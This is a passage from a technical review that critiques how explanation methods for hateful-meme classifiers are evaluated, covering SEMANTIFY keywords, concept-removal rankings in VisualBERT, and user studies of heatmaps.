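Leakage can also make attribution methods look better than they are. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out that SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients all score features for a chosen label, usually the predicted one. Features that count against the label get low scores, so a reader who sees only the top features may find the label more convincing than the full input justifies. In their hypothetical example, a hospital note reads "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", a patient with a 55% chance of being readmitted might appear to have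 an 80% chance.

Some of Integrated Gradients' score of 65 may therefore also come from leakage. But Integrated Gradients can select only from the words in its input, whereas SEMANTIFY starts from tens of thousands of candidates, which gives it far more chances to find words that match the label. The gap between their scores reflects this larger choice of words as well as any difference in how well the two methods describe the classifier's reasons.

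### Tests designed for words in the input

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also report comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. Both start from a text x and an explanation r made up of words taken from it. F is the model's probability for the label it predicted from the full text:

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without r)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(r)

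Suppose a classifier gives a caption a 0.9 probability of being hateful. The probability falls to 0.3 when a tester deletes the highlighted words and to 0.8 when she keeps only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, which suggests that the highlighted words mattered. Sufficiency is the second drop, 0.1, which suggests that they were almost enough by themselves. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name.

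DeYoung and colleagues designed these measures for extracts from a text, but a tester cannot delete "racism" from a meme that does not contain the word. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues therefore measured how the keywords affected the simulator's confidence, since the simulator can take them as an extra input. As a result, the numbers describe the simulator rather than the classifier that needs explaining.

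The comparison also puts attribution at a disadvantage. The words that Integrated Gradients selects are already in the simulator's input, so adding or removing a second copy should make little difference. On a 100-point scale, its comprehensiveness was 0.3, compared with 2.7 to 5.6 for SEMANTIFY, but a perfectly faithful attribution method could have scored just as low. A better test would delete the selected words from the meme and rerun the classifier, as DeYoung and colleagues do with other attribution methods.

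The same problem helps explain why adding words from any of the attribution methods left the simulator's F1 score at 79. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues say these words provide no information beyond the input. An attribution can show which words mattered, but this may not help a simulator much. Poché and colleagues found that word scores from LIME improved their simulators' predictions only slightly. Concepts and written explanations also brought only small gains when the labels were visible.

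Integrated Gradients scored 16.0 on sufficiency, and SEMANTIFY scored between 6.9 and 16.0. Sufficiency measures how much the keywords convey without the meme, so it favours keywords that leak the label.

### Ratings of the keywords

Five people rated keywords for 200 memes on a scale from 1 to 5. SEMANTIFY's keywords averaged 3.32 for relevance to the meme's content and 3.30 for how fully they covered the meme. Keywords from Integrated Gradients averaged 2.51 and 2.44 on the same measures.

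Three of the five raters had co-written the study, and the other two were undergraduates. The raters agreed closely, but that does not rule out a shared preference. The authors could probably have recognised their own method's keywords, since these often include words that are not in the meme.

The raters also scored keywords chosen by CLIP similarity alone, without the other filters. These averaged 2.77 for relevance, higher than Integrated Gradients, even though CLIP similarity doesn't depend on the classifier's decision. If the classifier had given every meme the opposite label, the keywords and the ratings they deserved would have been the same. The keywords have some connection to the classifier, which uses CLIP's embeddings, but they cannot show which of CLIP's associations affected the label.

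The ratings measure plausibility because raters judged the keywords against the meme. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need an explanation.

DeYoung and colleagues found, using film reviews, that one method can score higher than another on plausibility but lower on faithfulness. They ranked words by LIME scores and by attention, the weight a model gives each word when it combines them. The attention ranking agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence, scoring 0.42 to LIME's 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more, by an average of 0.19 compared with 0.13 for attention.

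People can also rate an explanation highly because it leaks the answer. Hase and colleagues asked online workers to rate explanations for 200 examples from each of two tasks. The best predictor of the ratings they tested was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. The workers rated sentences rather than keywords for memes, but SEMANTIFY's raters may also have preferred words that fit the label.

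### A harmless Hitler meme and a misread cat meme

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also used the keywords to investigate individual mistakes. In one case, the classifier flagged a joke about Hitler that the dataset labels as harmless. SEMANTIFY returned "jew", "holocaust" and "hitler", while Integrated Gradients returned "wearing", ":wtf", "normal" and "adolf". The researchers concluded that Hitler's face had caused the false alarm.

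The keywords make that a reasonable suspicion, especially because they are nearly the same as those for a meme that the classifier correctly flagged: "jews", "holocaust", "nazis" and "hitler". The overlap suggests that the classifier responds to the subject and gives too little weight to whether the meme attacks anyone. A developer could use that clue to find harmless memes on the subject and add them to the training data. A moderator would learn less, because the keywords would not help her tell the false alarm from the correct decision.

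The keywords do not show that the face caused the false alarm. Integrated Gradients highlighted "adolf", so the name was probably in the text that GPT-2 received, either in the meme or in the machine-written description of the picture. A tester could put another man's face in the picture and leave the text alone, then restore the face and change the text, to see which change removes the false alarm.

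Attribution also found a relevant word here, along with three less helpful ones. One of these, "normal", appears in three of the four Integrated Gradients lists that the researchers printed. It is also one of the classifier's two possible labels, so it may have come from the instructions to GPT-2 rather than from the memes. If so, limiting Integrated Gradients to the meme's own words would have made the comparison fairer.

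The other mistake was a racist meme that the classifier classified as normal. SEMANTIFY returned "cats", "cat", "lunch" and "eat", and Integrated Gradients returned "see", "normal", "lunch" and "let's". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied on the word "cat" and had not seen enough similar memes in training to recognise the racism. It probably missed the slur that people of a certain origin eat cats. SEMANTIFY's keywords don't state this slur, but a reader who knows it can infer it from "cat" and "eat".

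CLIP similarity alone returned four variants of "cat" for this meme, so "cat" may be on SEMANTIFY's list only because the meme is about a cat. Replacing the cat with another animal, such as a cow, would help show whether the classifier relied on the cat.

The fourth filter would probably have removed a word like "racism" from the keywords, because it would lead GPT-2 to "offensive" and the meme's label was "normal". The word's absence is therefore weak evidence that the classifier detected no racism. The classifier might have missed the racism, or it might have detected some and given more weight to the harmless-looking cat. SEMANTIFY could return the same four keywords in either case, although a developer would need to fix the two faults differently.

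## A comparison in which attribution is applied to concepts

SEMANTIFY had far more words to choose from than Integrated Gradients, so the gap between their results could come from the available words or from how each method scores them. In *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024) removed the difference in available words. They gave a meme classifier 18 named concepts as an extra input, so that attribution methods could score concepts such as "racism" directly. They then compared those scores with the effect of removing each concept. Two of the three had also worked on SEMANTIFY.

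### Eighteen concepts as an extra input

Three postgraduate students each built a list of concepts from the Hateful Memes dataset, adding only concepts not already on their list. The researchers kept the list with the highest total CLIP similarity to the memes, a measure that may favour longer lists. The chosen list includes "holocaust", "racism", "misogynistic", "immigration" and "white supremacy". The most common concept apart from "funny" is "indecency", with 831 memes, and the rarest is "international relation", with 88. The annotators could see the dataset's labels and were told to mark harmless memes as "funny", so that concept largely duplicates the label.

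The classifier is VisualBERT with one addition. Each concept has an embedding cᵢ of 768 numbers, and a weighted sum combines the 18 embeddings into one list of the same length:

L = Σ wᵢcᵢ

VisualBERT receives L as if it were another image region. Each weight wᵢ has a static part, which is the same for every meme, and a dynamic part, which depends on the meme's text.

A procedure called dynamic routing calculates the dynamic part. For each word piece, it measures the match with every concept and converts the 18 results into shares that add up to 1, so the concepts compete for each word. It then uses concept i's shares to average the word pieces' embeddings, after a trained adjustment, into a list of numbers sᵢ. The dynamic weight depends on the length of that list, ‖sᵢ‖:

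‖sᵢ‖² / (1 + ‖sᵢ‖²)

A length of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.2, and a length of 3 gives 0.9.

As described, these weights depend on the text but not on the picture. Each concept would therefore have the same weight whether the caption "look how many people love you" appeared over a tumbleweed or a crowd, and VisualBERT would have to distinguish the two cases later.

The researchers also describe no training step that rewards the network for giving high weights to the concepts annotators chose for a meme. The embedding for "racism" enters the network for every meme, and training adjusts its weight only to improve the hateful-or-harmless classification. Nothing guarantees that the network uses that embedding to represent racism. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, bases its output only on scores for named concepts. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this design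 to hate speech in text, using a language model to score each text against a list of adjectives.

### Making the classifier use the concepts

The text and picture usually contain enough information for VisualBERT to classify a meme, so ordinary training might leave L unused. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training. They add two small classifiers, one that predicts the label from L alone and one that predicts it from VisualBERT's output for the text and picture, without L. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of these classifiers' gradients before they reach the rest of the network, so the resulting updates make the small classifiers' task harder instead of easier. The main classifier, which uses the text, picture and L together, trains normally.

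If this training worked perfectly, neither source would predict the label alone, but the two together would. For example, if a meme were labelled hateful whenever two coin tosses differed, knowing one toss would not help predict the label, but knowing both would determine it. The researchers do not report how well the small classifiers could still predict the label, so it is unclear how close the training came to this goal. The full classifier reached an F1 score of 70.4 on 660 test memes after training on 7,840.

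### Removing a concept and its traces

To measure a concept's effect on one meme, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues set its weight to zero and record how far the predicted probability moves:

Rᵢ = |F(t, v, L − wᵢcᵢ) − F(t, v, L)|

Here t is the text, v is the picture and F is the probability. If removing "racism" lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, the removal score for "racism" is 0.2. Sorting the concepts by this score gives what the researchers call the causal ranking.

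Related concepts complicate the measurement, because "nazism" might stand in for "holocaust" once "holocaust" is gone. A step called de-confounding is meant to stop this. The researchers train a matrix W to reconstruct each embedding cᵢ from the mixture that lacks it, L − wᵢcᵢ. They then find a matrix P that projects any list of numbers onto the null space of W, which is the set of inputs that W turns into zero. After they replace every cᵢ with Pcᵢ, the mixture becomes P(L − wᵢcᵢ), and

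W P (L − wᵢcᵢ) = 0

The proof is correct, but it covers only the matrix W. Suppose the mixture records "holocaust" in two places and W uses only the first. The projection erases the first, but a newly trained matrix can still use the second. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a method for erasing concepts, retrains a nonlinear classifier every few rounds because a new one can find traces that earlier edits missed. VisualBERT is also nonlinear, so a guarantee about one matrix is weak evidence of what VisualBERT can recover.

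VisualBERT can also combine the edited mixture with the meme. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an example, much like the two coins, in which an edited representation contains no information about an attribute on its own but determines it completely when combined with a second fact. The caption and picture could supply that second fact. They may also supply the concept directly, since removing "holocaust" from L does not change a caption about ovens and gas.

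The projection can also remove too much. Take two concepts with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights of 1. Removing either one leaves the other, so W has to turn each into the other by swapping the two numbers. The only input that this W turns into zero is (0, 0), so P replaces both concepts with zeros, and the theorem still holds. Embeddings of 768 numbers leave more room for information to survive, but the theorem does not guarantee that any will. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a similar problem in text classifiers. When the unwanted concept was correlated with the label, null-space projection also removed information that the classifier needed, and eventually reduced it to random guessing.

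Before de-confounding, a few concepts ranked highest for almost every meme. Afterwards, all 18 concepts had similar average removal scores. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues interpret this as an absence of bias, but it could also mean that the projection erased much of what made the concepts different. Some concepts should probably matter more than others on average, since "indecency" applies to about nine times as many memes as "international relation".

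### Why most attribution scores disagreed with the removal ranking

The researchers ranked the 18 concepts for each test meme with six attribution methods. Two of these, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, approximate Shapley values using gradients and DeepLIFT respectively. They used Kendall's correlation to compare each ranking with the removal ranking. This correlation is the share of concept pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The other two columns compare the rankings with human labels.

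| Ranking | Kendall correlation with removal | Precision at five | Recall at five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients (saliency) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Input times gradient | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Removal | 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that simple methods may capture causes better, and that a high attribution score does not guarantee a causal effect. A more mundane explanation is that removal scores discard the direction of a change, while most attribution methods keep it.

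Suppose four concepts change the probability by 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and an attribution method returns exactly those numbers. Sorting them by value keeps that order, but sorting them by size gives 0.4, −0.3, −0.2, 0.1. The two orders agree on only three of the six pairs, so the correlation is zero even though every attribution is correct.

Plain gradients probably avoided this problem. The researchers used Captum, a software library that returns absolute values for plain gradients by default, and the paper does not mention changing that setting.

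The design of the classifier gives plain gradients a further advantage. If we ignore a concept's influence on its own weight, the chain rule gives:

∂F/∂cᵢ = wᵢ × ∂F/∂L

The last factor is the same for all 18 concepts, so sorting concepts by the size of their gradients just sorts them by the size of their weights. Removing a concept subtracts wᵢcᵢ from L, which for small changes gives:

Rᵢ ≈ |wᵢ| × |cᵢ · ∂F/∂L|

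The weight appears in both formulas, so the correlation of 0.86 may mainly reflect large differences in weight between concepts. It is weak evidence that plain gradients find causes in other classifiers.

The result for input times gradient is more informative. Its score for a concept is wᵢ(cᵢ · ∂F/∂L), which is the approximation above with its sign kept, yet its correlation with removal was zero. This is easier to explain by the sign scrambling the order of the concepts than by the method ignoring causes. Sorting the same scores by absolute value would be an easy test of this.

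The comparison is also flawed because the researchers de-confounded the concepts for the removal ranking but not for the attribution methods, so the two kinds of ranking describe different versions of the classifier. This mismatch could also have lowered the correlations, though plain gradients still scored well.

### Agreement with human labels

Annotators marked which of the 18 concepts applied to each hateful test meme. Precision at five is the share of a ranking's top five concepts that the annotators marked, and recall at five is the share of the marked concepts that appear in the top five. Precision at five was 0.18 for the removal ranking and 0.19 to 0.21 for the attribution methods.

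Attribution therefore matched people's labels about as well as the causal ranking did. Once "racism" is an input, an ordinary attribution method can score it like any other feature. With a raw meme, these methods have no input that represents the concept, which is a separate problem from how they calculate scores.

The experiment's design demonstrates this, and its results add little evidence. Ranking the 18 concepts at random would give an average top-five recall of 5/18, or 0.28, and all seven rankings scored between 0.26 and 0.31. Comparing precision with recall suggests that the annotators marked about 3.4 concepts per meme, which would give a random ranking a precision of about 0.19. The seven rankings agree with people equally well because none does much better than chance.

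A program that always returned the same five concepts might have beaten them all. Leaving out "funny", the five most common concepts are "indecency", "holocaust", "nazism", "extremism" and "immigration", and together they make up 48% of the annotators' concept labels. If the test memes are similar, the program's recall would be nearly one half.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use the match with human labels to measure whether the classifier is right for the right reasons. If the match is poor, the classifier may rely on the wrong concepts, in which case a faithful ranking should disagree with people, or the ranking may be wrong about which concepts the classifier relies on. The first explanation is quite likely because training never tied the concept weights to the annotators' choices, but the scores are not enough to rule out the second.

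When the researchers switched off either dynamic routing or adversarial training, the removal ranking's precision fell from 0.18 to 0.14, which they take as evidence that both parts are needed. Precision rose to 0.20 without de-confounding, but they defend that part on the grounds that a concept has not been removed if the remaining ones can reconstruct it. Their argument is reasonable, but these comparisons cannot show which parts work, because every figure is at or below chance level and there are no margins of error. The removal ranking was also less useful than most of the attribution rankings in helping a simulator predict the classifier's output.

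The paper starts from the claim that no attribution method could identify "racism" in the raw memes, and supports it with example memes rather than a measured test. Taken literally, the claim needs no test because it follows from the definition of an attribution. But a few examples cannot show how often a reader could infer racism from the highlighted parts.

### When Integrated Gradients equals removal

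An appendix to the paper shows that Integrated Gradients can produce the removal ranking after all. Suppose a researcher scores one concept at a time, with a baseline of zeros for that concept and with the text, picture and other concepts held fixed. By completeness, the scores for the concept's 768 numbers must add up to:

F(cᵢ, everything else) − F(0, everything else)

Here, Integrated Gradients gives the change in the classifier's output when the concept is removed, and the absolute value of that change is the removal score. Running the classifier twice, with and without the concept, would give the same result faster.

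The result requires a zero embedding to have the same effect as a zero weight, which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues list as an assumption. Dynamic routing complicates this assumption because the concepts' shares of each word add up to 1, so setting one embedding to zero changes the weights of the others unless the researcher freezes them.

In practice, people usually run Integrated Gradients on all the inputs at once, and then the two rankings can differ even when every effect is positive. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 when "racism", "immigration" and "violence" are present, and let the output be:

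F = 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.35x₃

With all three concepts present, removing either "racism" or "immigration" lowers the output by 0.5, and removing "violence" lowers it by 0.35. Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline splits the joint effect of "racism" and "immigration", giving 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively, which moves "violence" from last place to first. Both results are valid, since the first measures the effect of removing one concept from the full set and the second divides up the effect of adding all three. The near-zero correlation in the main experiment therefore does not show that Integrated Gradients reports mere correlations.

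The removal score is also causal only in a narrow sense. It measures the effect of removing one embedding inside the classifier, not the effect of changing the meme itself so that it is no longer racist. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures the second kind of effect for text. For example, GPT-4o writes a medical forum post from a list of symptoms, then rewrites it with one symptom changed and the other details controlled. The reference effect is the difference between a classifier's outputs for the two posts.

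Toker and colleagues then checked how often explanation methods correctly ranked the effects of two changes. On the medical posts, a method that erases a symptom from the classifier's internal numbers was right 46% of the time, which is about chance. The best method, which looks for a similar post with the changed symptom, was right 75% of the time. Erasing internal numbers differs somewhat from dropping one of 18 explicit inputs, but the result is a reason not to assume that removing a concept inside a model reveals its effect in the world.

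### What the rankings suggest about individual memes

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use the top five concepts to judge individual decisions. For one antisemitic meme, the annotators marked "holocaust", "nazism", "genocide" and "extremism". The top five concepts in the removal ranking were "violence", "holocaust", "nazism", "anti-muslim" and "terrorism". Two of the five match, and the researchers conclude that the classifier flagged the meme for the right reason. But five concepts chosen at random would include at least two of the four marked ones about 30% of the time.

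For a second antisemitic meme, the removal ranking gave "international relation", "immoral", "anti-muslim", "politics" and "misogynistic". None of these concepts fits the meme, so the researchers conclude that the classifier was right for the wrong reason. GradientSHAP's list for the same meme included "racism", "holocaust" and "genocide". This list looks more plausible to readers, but the researchers consider the removal list more faithful to the classifier. They may be right if the removal score is sound.

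They also examined six mistakes. The classifier flagged a harmless meme containing the name "Mohammed", for which the top concepts were "anti-muslim", "terrorism", "genocide", "violence" and "adult". The researchers blame a bias in the dataset towards such words. The mistake resembles the false alarm over "Islamic", which ordinary word attribution exposed. The concepts also hint at what the classifier may associate with the name, though nobody replaced the name to see whether the label changed. Another harmless meme contained the word "jew", and its top concepts included "violence", "genocide" and "nazism".

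Conversely, the classifier labelled an offensive pun on SpongeBob, a cartoon character, as harmless. Its top concepts were "indecency", "holocaust", "funny", "immigration" and "racism". The researchers suggest that the classifier lacked the background knowledge needed to interpret the pun and that the smiling face contributed to the error. "Funny" fits a harmless label, but removal scores have no sign, so the list doesn't show whether "funny" pushed the output towards harmless or "racism" pushed it towards offensive. Reporting the sign would have fixed this without extra work.

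"Violence" and "holocaust" each appear in four of the six concept lists, and the list for the SpongeBob pun includes "holocaust". A developer who read only one list might take "holocaust" as a clue about that meme, when it may rank high for many memes.

### Whether adversarial training changes the model being explained

Explanations of this classifier do not apply to an ordinary VisualBERT, which classifies memes from their text and picture alone. Adversarial training penalises the network for doing that. A platform that already runs a classifier could not use this method to find out why that classifier removed a post. It would have to train a new one, which might remove different posts for different reasons.

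Bandyopadhyay and colleagues treat the change as the purpose of the method. They want to force VisualBERT to base its decisions on concepts that people can inspect, and they say that without adversarial training the concepts would add almost nothing to what the meme already provides. They also say gradient reversal addresses the worry that a removed concept survives in the text and picture, because it stops the meme alone from determining the label and makes the classifier use the concept input.

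This is a fair reply if the goal is to build a more transparent classifier, but it holds only if the training worked. When Kumar and colleagues used adversarial training to try to remove a concept from text classifiers, about as much of the concept remained on most of their datasets as in a classifier trained normally. The meme study removes information about the label instead, so its training may have worked better, but it would need to show that the text and picture alone no longer predict the label. Even then, a network can depend on L without using each of L's 18 parts in the way that part's name suggests.

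A newer method changes less of the original model. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, freeze a trained network and add a layer of labelled concepts and a new output stage on top. The input affects the output only through the concepts, and absent concepts contribute nothing. They tested this on photographs of birds with 112 labelled attributes, such as a yellow belly, by switching off each concept in turn. Concepts present in the photograph accounted for 91.3% of the total change in the output, compared with 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model. Yet the bottleneck model correctly identified 97.7% of the attributes, so a network can recognise a concept accurately and still base its decision on others.

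Their explanations describe the new output stage, not the one it replaces, so part of the objection remains. A bird's belly is also visible in the photograph, and people can agree on its colour more easily than on whether a joke is "immoral" or "extremist". This difference may matter a good deal. When Rountree and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the concepts in a flight-control task, the share of the effect carried by the right concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while the network's accuracy at recognising them hardly changed.

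## Experiments with people who read heatmaps

Even an accurate heatmap is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. The main SEMANTIFY experiments used a trained model in place of human readers. Other researchers have shown heatmaps to people and tested what they could work out about a network. Most of these studies use photographs of animals and everyday objects, where the evidence is visible, so the task is easier than it would be with memes.

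### Captions written into photographs

To judge whether people read a heatmap correctly, researchers need to know what the network used. For such a test, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote a word into each of a set of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. In one version of the training set, the word always named the object, so a network could learn either to recognise a taxi or to read the word "cab". In other versions, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each with a different share of random captions.

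They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on these, while one that relied on the photographs should do about as well as before. For taxis, all four networks relied mainly on the photograph, even the one whose captions had always been right. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the photograph when the captions were less reliable.

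Fifty online workers each saw heatmaps from one network, either the one trained with only correct captions or the one trained with only random captions. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of object and method. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, rated how much the photograph and the caption each mattered to the network, and gave a confidence rating.

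The workers identified the more important clue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For taxis, they thought the caption was the more important clue for the network trained on correct captions. They saw no clear difference for the other network, even though its training captions were random words that could not have helped it. Whenever one method's maps led workers to the right answer, the other's did not.

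Fifty workers gave six answers each, so luck alone could move the result of the 300 answers by about six percentage points either way. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit from the maps unlikely, but not a small one. The test of the networks shows that a network could recognise a taxi from the photograph alone, but a network that could use either the photograph or the caption would also pass, even if the caption affected its output just as much. This doubt does not apply to the network trained on random captions, because those captions did not help identify the object.

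The workers only had to choose between two visible things in known places, a task for which heatmaps should be most useful. One likely difficulty is that the caption covered far less of the image than the photograph did, so workers had to judge whether a few bright pixels outweighed many faint ones. Hee and colleagues faced a similar imbalance between image regions and words.

The choice of method may also matter. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) describes a study by Achtibat and colleagues in which people judged whether a network relied on an irrelevant quirk of its training images. Grad-CAM maps helped them, but with Integrated Gradients they did no better than guessing.

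### Predicting a network's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people learn to predict a network's answers. They recruited 1,150 online participants and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their screening. Each person took part in one of three scenarios and saw maps from one of six attribution methods, no maps, or control maps. The control maps highlighted whatever stands out to the eye and did not depend on the network.

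In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw no maps while predicting, so a map could not give away the answer, as SEMANTIFY's keywords may have done. The table shows how often participants predicted correctly in the last round.

| Scenario | Without maps | With maps, by method | Methods with a statistically significant benefit over all three tests |
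|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 63% | 68% to 84% | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Leaves | 79% | 80% to 86% | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 59% | 54% to 63% | None |

In the first scenario, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Colin and colleagues chose photographs that the network got wrong half the time, so recognizing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps reached 84% accuracy. Once they noticed that the maps highlighted the snow, they had learned most of the network's rule.

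The leaves came from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, so participants had to find subtler features such as veins and leaf edges. Maps helped most at the start. After five examples, participants with plain gradient maps predicted 83% of the answers, and those without maps predicted 70%. By the last test the gap had shrunk to four points, which suggests the maps mainly helped people learn faster.

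The fox scenario used a standard image classifier that often confuses the two species, and again half of its answers were wrong. No method helped participants predict which species the classifier would choose. The control maps did not clearly help in any scenario, so the gains with huskies and leaves probably did not come from participants paying closer attention when shown any map.

Colin and colleagues then investigated why the maps had failed with the foxes. They measured faithfulness by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the network's score fell. Neither poor faithfulness, by this measure, nor the maps' visual complexity explained the failure. But maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. The researchers conclude that a heatmap shows where a network's evidence is but not what that evidence is. If the map highlights an animal's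 ear, for example, the reader still does not know whether the network responded to a pointed tip or a broad base.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three scenarios, and maps failed in just one of them. The network's mistakes with foxes may have followed no rule simple enough for anyone to learn from 15 photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) considers another possibility, that the networks themselves are the problem because they classify images too differently from people. In that case, a better explanation method might not be enough.

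### Which features people notice

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) also asked people what they thought a network was using. Their 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, including some misses and false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network.

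Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is less than one photograph in 14 and was barely statistically significant. The maps did not change how confident people felt. Overall, participants expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right 43% of the time.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. For each photograph, participants listed two or three features that they thought affected the network. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle, from general ones, such as background, colour and image quality. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features listed by participants who had seen maps, and 54.6% of those listed by the others. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often, and background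 and colour less often.

It is unclear whether this change brought them closer to the truth, because the researchers did not establish which features the network used. The researchers worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as brightness and contrast, which can affect the output but have no particular location. Similarly, a reader who sees a highlighted frog in a meme may name the frog and look no further, although the study did not test this.

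### A review of 68 studies

Müller reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps affect people's performance, 47 of which compared heatmaps with a baseline that had no explanation. Of these 47, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect in at least one comparison and 30% found some cost. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can count in several groups, for example if heatmaps helped with one kind of image and made no difference with another.

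Müller warns against reading too much into these percentages, because they don't measure the size or consistency of the effects. A study that found a broad benefit but harm in one condition counts equally toward benefit and harm. She also included studies regardless of quality, and only about half reported a statistical analysis of how people performed.

The benefit of heatmaps varied with the type of task. Some tasks were about the network, such as finding its biases or predicting its answers, while in others people classified the images themselves. The evidence of a benefit was most consistent when people were looking for faults or biases in a network. Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images, whether of everyday objects or medical scans. The main exception was training, where heatmaps helped beginners learn to tell similar categories apart.

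In several studies, heatmaps also made people more willing to accept a network's wrong answers, and in one study they led doctors to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients. If these results carry over to memes, a developer looking for a trigger word such as "Islamic" has more to gain from a heatmap than a moderator who must decide what a meme means. The moderator might even become more likely to accept a false alarm.

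Müller concludes that heatmaps are useful mainly when the location of the evidence a network used also makes clear what that evidence was. A highlight over the snow nearly gives the answer in the husky scenario, while a highlight over the face in the fox scenario leaves many possibilities open. She suggests combining heatmaps with explanations that name or illustrate a concept, and cites six studies in which such combinations did better than heatmaps alone.

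That evidence is weaker than it looks. Müller points out that researchers often design these comparisons to show the advantages of their own new method. In the caption experiment, which is one of the six studies, the workers saw only heatmaps. Kim and colleagues compared their concept-based scores with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions, so they did not test whether people could use those scores.

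In another study from the review, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed participants only the highlighted segments of a photograph and asked them to classify it. Participants found this easier when a single object defined the category than when the category depended on the whole scene or on how objects related to each other. This study comes closer to the problem of implied meaning, because the tumbleweed insult also depends on a relation, in this case between the picture and the caption.

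### Heatmaps for a chosen word

With CLIP and similar models, users can draw a heatmap for any word they type. A map for "racism", for example, would show which parts of an image raise its similarity to that word. This seems to solve the problem, because the word gives the meaning of the highlighted region.

But the highlighted region may have little to do with the word. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that a map for "cat" can highlight a dog, and they trace the problem to the model's text embeddings. Let a and b be the embeddings of "dog" and "cat", each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Then b splits into a part that points the same way as a and a remainder r at right angles to it:

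b = cos θ × a + r

For many methods, the map depends on the text embedding at least roughly linearly, which gives:

map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for r

The map for "cat" contains a fainter copy of the map for "dog" because the embeddings of the two words overlap. This overlap can be large. Bilgiç and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.59 between pairs of names from 1,000 image categories. Similarly, a map for "racism" could highlight a man's face mostly because the embedding of "racism" overlaps with that of "man". A moderator could easily take the highlight as evidence that the model had detected racism.

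Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing the parts of a word's embedding it shares with a list of other words before drawing the map. This works only for overlaps with words on the list, so someone has to anticipate which words might cause confusion. That may be harder for an abstract word such as "racism" than for "cat".

Studies that tell readers which word a heatmap is for cannot show whether they could have worked out the word from the map. In Schneider's experiment with paintings, participants compared the maps with their own marks for a given word, and those marks were sometimes wrong. In Botticelli's painting of mourners around the dead Christ, participants often marked other women as the Virgin Mary. A map that highlighted the same wrong figure would have ranked well, regardless of what CLIP had used.

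### From visible objects to implied meaning

Recent user studies of image classifiers still mostly concern visible objects. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants used a heatmap to classify a partly masked photograph, which tests whether the highlighted area is recognisable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. These ratings measure satisfaction, and the caption experiment showed that people can be confident about a map they have misread.

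*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a more encouraging result about confidence. Participants used explanations based on the parts of a bird and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Their ratings averaged 2.95 when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong. However, people can often tell for themselves whether they have recognised a bird, so the explanations may not have caused this difference.

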